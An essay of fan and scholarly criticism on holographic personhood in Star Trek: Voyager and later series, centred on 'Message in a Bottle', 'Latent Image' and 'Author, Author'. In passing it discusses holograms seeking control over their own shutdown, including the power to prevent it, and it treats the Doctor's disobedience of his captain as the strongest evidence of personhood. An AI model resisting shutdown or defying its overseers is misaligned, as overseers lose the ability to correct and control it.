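Rekar has some reason to be suspicious. According to Memory Alpha, Nevala finds a log showing that the Doctor came aboard as a transmission with a Starfleet signature. Starfleet officers did send him, though the log doesn't show from where. The Romulans don't believe the Doctor when he says he comes from the Delta Quadrant, and neither did the Mark II. But Rekar loses the ship because he is looking for a living accomplice and never thinks of a second hologram.

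Rekar doesn't quite act as if he believed his own theory, either. He questions the Doctor, as nobody would question a scalpel, and sneers at him and threatens him. He treats the Doctor as one might treat a tool only after the answers disappoint him, when he threatens to extract the Doctor's algorithms and study them separately. Memory Alpha says that this would badly damage or destroy the Doctor's program, and calls it killing him. A second page on the fan site TV Tropes, *YMMV / Star Trek Voyager S 4 E 13 Message In A Bottle*, finds the threat more ominous in hindsight, because *Star Trek: Picard* (2020) gave the Romulans a deep distrust of artificial intelligence. Rekar seems contemptuous rather than afraid. Romulans aren't alone in wanting to take an artificial being apart to study it. In "The Measure of a Man", a 1989 episode of *The Next Generation*, the Starfleet scientist Bruce Maddox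 wants to dismantle the android Data to see how he works.

Rekar is wrong about the operator, but that alone doesn't make the Doctor a person. The Prometheus's computer can fly three ships at once and destroy a warbird once someone has given it an attack pattern and a target, and nobody suggests that it has interests of its own.

### Six weeks old

The Doctor sees himself differently. In the dialogue TV Tropes reproduces, he tells the Mark II that he is "as close to a sentient life-form as any hologram could hope to be". This is oddly modest for him, since it stops just short of claiming to be sentient. He supports the claim by boasting about friends, aliens and sex. On this view, a hologram earns personhood by running for a long time and having a hard life.

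Christopher L. Bennett, who writes *Star Trek* novels, argues in a comment under DeCandido's review that the Doctor's sentience was supposed to be a fluke, the result of long use in exceptionally difficult conditions. The Mark II has no such history, so Bennett thinks he should have been written as a sophisticated "NPC" (non-player character, a game character controlled by the computer) rather than as a full partner for the Doctor. Another commenter, xomic, replied that by this point in the series the writers were forgetting that the Doctor's sentience was meant to be unusual.

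Xomic is half right. Whoever wrote the Doctor's line about sentient life-forms remembered the premise, but the same script gives the Mark II fears, wishes and a change of heart. He first responds to the Romulans by trying to switch himself off. A few hours later, the Doctor is a prisoner and the Mark II is alone in the tube, with nobody to give him orders or admire him. He could switch himself off then, but he fakes the contamination and gasses the ship. When the battle seems lost, he mourns his "brilliant existence cut short", with no time to explore the universe, smell the roses or have sex. TV Tropes traces this to the Doctor's boasting, which has shown the Mark II what he would be missing.

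Bennett wouldn't accept the lament as proof. He points out that a programmer can easily make a game character talk as if it knew it was in a game. He thinks the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, shows how well an unthinking machine can mimic a thinking one. Alan Turing proposed the test as a practical substitute for asking whether machines think. Bennett would rather know whether a machine starts its own actions and pursues its own desires instead of responding to an audience, and whether experience changes it. He says Joi, the holographic companion in the film *Blade Runner 2049*, fails by this standard because every wish she expresses is about her owner.

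By these standards the Mark II does very well. Nearly all his wishes are about himself, he carries out the gas attack without an audience, and he is braver at the end of the day than at the beginning. The episode doesn't rule out another explanation, that the Doctor had set the goal and any good planning program would look for a second way into the vents when the first one closed. But much the same is true of most of what the Doctor does, and Bennett accepts that the Doctor is sentient. Bennett's objection shows that the writers were inconsistent about where sentience comes from, but it gives no reason to think that the Mark II lacks it.

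A commenter called kaitlyn doubts the premise was ever sound. She thinks the Doctor was sentient early on, and that Kes mostly persuaded him to admit it. Her best evidence is the diagnostic hologram in "The Swarm", who knows what he is as soon as he appears and ends by reflecting on his short existence. She also cites the holograms in "Flesh and Blood" (2000), which contain part of the Doctor's program and which the Hirogen hunt for sport. She doesn't think every hologram is a person, though. One in the same episode can only follow a script, and she suspects that even an EMH becomes a person only after running long enough to question its own existence, or after somebody prompts it to.

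This explains the Mark II better than Bennett or xomic does. The Doctor prompts the Mark II much as Kes once prompted him, though less kindly and mainly because he needs help with the canisters.

### The off switch

Kes first argues for the Doctor in "Eye of the Needle" (1995), set in the early months of the voyage, when he hasn't been running long. She tells Janeway that he is alive. "No, he's not," Janeway replies, in dialogue quoted on MetaFilter's *Star Trek: Voyager: Eye of the Needle Rewatch* (2017). Kes says that he is self-aware and can communicate and learn. Janeway answers that he does so because somebody programmed him to. Crew members have complained about his manners, and she has been thinking of having him reprogrammed.

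Janeway still goes to see the Doctor and asks what he needs. He first guesses that she means reprogramming. He would like people to turn him off when they leave, because he spends hours in sickbay with nothing to do. He also objects to being turned off at inconvenient moments. According to DeCandido's rewatch of the episode (2020), he has been waiting to get back to an experiment. Janeway offers him control over his deactivation, including the power to prevent it, and he says he might like that.

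If personhood takes years to earn, he was not yet a person in this scene, and Kes should not have won the argument. But Janeway agrees only to treat him better, without conceding that he is alive. One MetaFilter commenter says her changes of mind often feel like experiments that she might reverse if they turned out badly. Another compares the conversation to one with a good boss and is glad it didn't need a courtroom.

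The m0vie blog lists the Mark II's repeated attempts to use his built-in off switch among the episode's sillier hologram jokes. The switch makes little sense as a way to escape danger, because his program would still be in the computer of a ship on its way to the Romulans, who could take it apart whether it was running or not. Switching himself off would only spare him the experience, and it is hard to see why a program that experiences nothing would want that. The Doctor had a similar wish in "Eye of the Needle", when the crew expected to go home without him and he asked Kes to make sure he was off before she left.

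Neither hologram has full control over whether he is on or off. When the Mark II turns himself off, the Doctor turns him back on, and a captain can overrule the Doctor.

### One Doctor or two

When Janeway warns that the transmission might destroy the Doctor, she assumes there is only one of him. A commenter called th1_, also writing under DeCandido's review, finds this maddening. Software doesn't disappear from one computer when someone sends it to another, so Voyager should have kept the original and sent a copy. Th1_ understands why the writers wouldn't want spare Doctors, but thinks they owed the audience at least a line of invented science to explain why the Doctor couldn't be copied.

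Bennett argues that a mind is a process that arises when the code runs, as a performance arises from sheet music. A second player with a copy of the music will still give a different performance. A copied Doctor would therefore be a new individual, like a twin, and moving the *same* Doctor would require some unbroken connection between the two computers. He suggests quantum entanglement, which would erase the original. Th1_ replies that if copying is so difficult, moving ought to be difficult too.

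The series contradicted its own assumption three months later. In "Living Witness", broadcast on 29 April 1998, raiders steal a module containing a backup of the Doctor. Seven hundred years later, the curator of a museum on their planet switches him on. The Doctor is appalled that the museum portrays Voyager as a warship with a murderous crew. He remembers his friends and wants to clear their names, whereas Bennett's theory would suggest that he had started from scratch. The local authorities treat him as a person when they warn him that he may have to answer for war crimes. He helps two hostile peoples make peace, works for many years as their surgical chancellor and then leaves for Earth because he longs for home.

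Bennett assumes that this backup was an experiment the crew couldn't repeat. His more convincing reason is that a character with a spare is never in much danger. In "Life Line", two years later, the crew again send their only Doctor, although, as *Star Trek Voyager Rewatch Life Line* (2021) points out, he takes up so much of the transmission that nobody else can send a letter.

A backup would have given Voyager a doctor in "Message in a Bottle" and let Paris go back to flying the ship. It would not have helped the Doctor on the Prometheus, who would still have been Rekar's prisoner, waiting for the Romulans to take him apart. After the theft in "Living Witness", two Doctors share the same past. One carries on with his life aboard Voyager, while the other wakes to find that everyone he knew has been dead for centuries. His loneliness is just as real even though the other Doctor had company.

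### A replicator in need of repair

"Latent Image" aired on 20 January 1999, almost exactly a year after "Message in a Bottle". During a routine examination, the Doctor finds traces of an operation on Harry Kim. He invented the procedure but doesn't remember performing it. With Seven's help, he discovers that Janeway has had part of his memory blocked.

Eighteen months earlier, an alien attack left Kim and another ensign, Ahni Jetal, with equally severe injuries. The Doctor had time to save only one. He chose Kim, and Jetal died. He could not stop asking himself whether he had chosen Kim because they were friends, and he broke down. The engineers couldn't resolve the conflict in his program, so Janeway removed his memory of the events and the crew kept them secret from him.

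When the Doctor asks Janeway how she would like it if he operated on her without her consent, she says she could learn to live with it if it saved her life, according to The Avocado's *You Talking Trek to Me?* (2021). This is a fair answer about the first operation, because surgeons do treat patients who can't consent. It doesn't justify eighteen months of lying, or her plan to repeat the operation while he is conscious and objecting.

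Janeway tells Seven that the Doctor is like a replicator, the machine that makes the crew's meals, and that a broken one needs repair. Seven replies that she is partly a machine herself and asks whether she can expect the same treatment. Janeway has no good answer. She lets the Doctor remember, and the crew take turns sitting with him. After two weeks he is no better. Then Janeway falls asleep beside him, and he notices that she has a fever and sends her to sickbay.

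Picardo called "Latent Image" "perhaps my favorite show, dramatically", in remarks reproduced on MetaFilter's *Star Trek: Voyager: Latent Image Rewatch* (2017). He liked the idea that the Doctor's adaptive programming would "double-cross him". A newly activated EMH could presumably have picked a patient and gone on to the next case, but the Doctor can't because he has spent years making friends. This is the best support in the series for the view that long experience matters. After six weeks, the Mark II has plenty of wishes but no past that could torment him like this.

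Jetal died near the end of the third season, so Janeway had already altered the Doctor's memory without asking him when, in "Message in a Bottle", she politely asked him to risk the transmission. When the Mark II called him delusional and he insisted that he was in perfect health, he didn't know that his memories of a dead patient were missing. The writers can't have planned this. They also forgot that Kes was still aboard when Jetal died, and she probably wouldn't have kept quiet about the missing memories.

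### An artist, but not a person

"Author, Author", broadcast on 18 April 2001, includes a hearing on whether the Doctor is a tool or a person. Ardon Broht, a publisher on Earth, releases the Doctor's holonovel before the Doctor has finished revising it, and says he can do so because a hologram has no rights. When Broht compares the Doctor to a replicator, Tuvok replies that he has never met a replicator that could compose music or perform microsurgery. Janeway, who made the same comparison two years earlier, now sides with the Doctor.

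The crew first argue that the Doctor is an author, then that he is a person. Their witnesses testify that he extended his own program to command the ship, taught Seven social skills, and disobeyed Janeway to help the hunted holograms of "Flesh and Blood". The disobedience is the strongest evidence, because a captain doesn't expect it from equipment. The arbitrator isn't ready to call the Doctor a person, but he rules that the Doctor is an artist with the right to control his work, and orders Broht to recall every copy.

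The compromise is shaky. According to DeCandido's rewatch of "Author, Author" (2021), the law defines an artist as a *person* who creates an original artistic work. The arbitrator has to stretch that definition just enough to cover the holonovel. DeCandido likes the incomplete victory, but thinks it idiotic that nobody mentions "The Measure of a Man", which he regards as the precedent for treating an artificial being as sentient. That precedent is narrower than he suggests. The judge ruled that Data was not Starfleet's property and could refuse to let Maddox dismantle him, but she left open whether he had a soul. Even so, the ruling would have been useful to Tuvok.

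Another weakness of his argument is that it succeeds by showing how exceptional the Doctor is, so it offers very little to a hologram who has never written a novel. The Mark I labourers gain nothing from it, and the Mark II, at six weeks old, would have had even less to show the arbitrator than the labourers.

In *'Author, Author' Can Teach Us A Lot About A.I. and Copyright* (StarTrek.com, 2020), Lauren Busser uses the ruling to discuss real computer programs. She cites the US Copyright Office's 2019 guidance that it would refuse to register a work that a machine produced without enough human involvement. She also describes a program for writing rap lyrics, which a high-school student built in 2017 and trained on 6,000 lines by Kanye West, and suggests that the first program to hold a copyright might not be far off.

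The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody at the hearing disputes that the Doctor wrote his holonovel or that he wants to revise it, while the lyric program had no opinion about its drafts. The harder question in the program's case was what its maker owed to West. Busser is more persuasive in arguing that the Doctor is an equal on Voyager but "just a piece of technology" in the Alpha Quadrant, because the people there haven't spent seven years with him. Picardo doesn't seem to expect a real successor to his character soon, judging by the title of Ryan Britt's Inverse interview with him, *Star Trek: Voyager's Most Famous AI Says AI Can't Ever Really Replace Humans*.

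### Scholars and sequels

Mariella Scerri and Victor Grech propose the EMH as an example of strong AI, the philosophical view that the right computational states are equivalent to mental states. If they are correct, the Mark II's age doesn't matter much, because a program in the right states has a mind whether it reached them in four years or six weeks.

In *Holo-Pursuits*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, Kim Louise Parrent (2017) focuses more on power. She treats the holograms of *The Next Generation* and *Voyager* as a subaltern class, a group that those in charge exploit and deny a voice. In her account, Starfleet excludes them from the living because they are artificial and only simulate organic beings. She asks whether they can win any real agency, and follows their resistance from the Doctor's authorship to the violent revolt in "Flesh and Blood".

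Parrent's approach fits Broht's case well, since his opinion of holograms also saves him money. A MetaFilter commenter argues similarly that Federation citizens in general use holodeck characters for target practice and sex, and would rather not wonder what they are. "Message in a Bottle" is a more awkward case for Parrent, because its holograms fight for Starfleet and are delighted with themselves when they win. But she defines a subject partly as someone who can make decisions and reflect on them, and the Mark II does reflect on his, at length, until the Doctor stops him.

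The Doctor mostly has better jobs in later series. In the second season of the animated *Star Trek: Prodigy* (2024), he is chief medical officer of a new Voyager and a successful holonovelist. He also saves a copy of a holographic Janeway and helps to install her on another ship, so copying a hologram has become a way to rescue one. *Picard* is less consistent, because its Federation bans androids but keeps using holograms. DeCandido finds this distinction as maddening as the silence about Data in "Author, Author".

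*Star Trek: Starfleet Academy* (2026) takes place in the 32nd century, when the Doctor has been active for more than 900 years and teaches at the academy. One student, SAM, is from a race of holograms. She has friends and a place in the class before she has a long history. When her program begins to fail, the Doctor and the head of the academy realise that her makers didn't give her a childhood, and that she can't cope with what has happened to her without one. Her makers rebuild her, and the Doctor spends seventeen years on her planet raising her as his daughter, while two weeks pass on Earth. Before this, he had been trying not to become attached to anyone else because he outlives them all.
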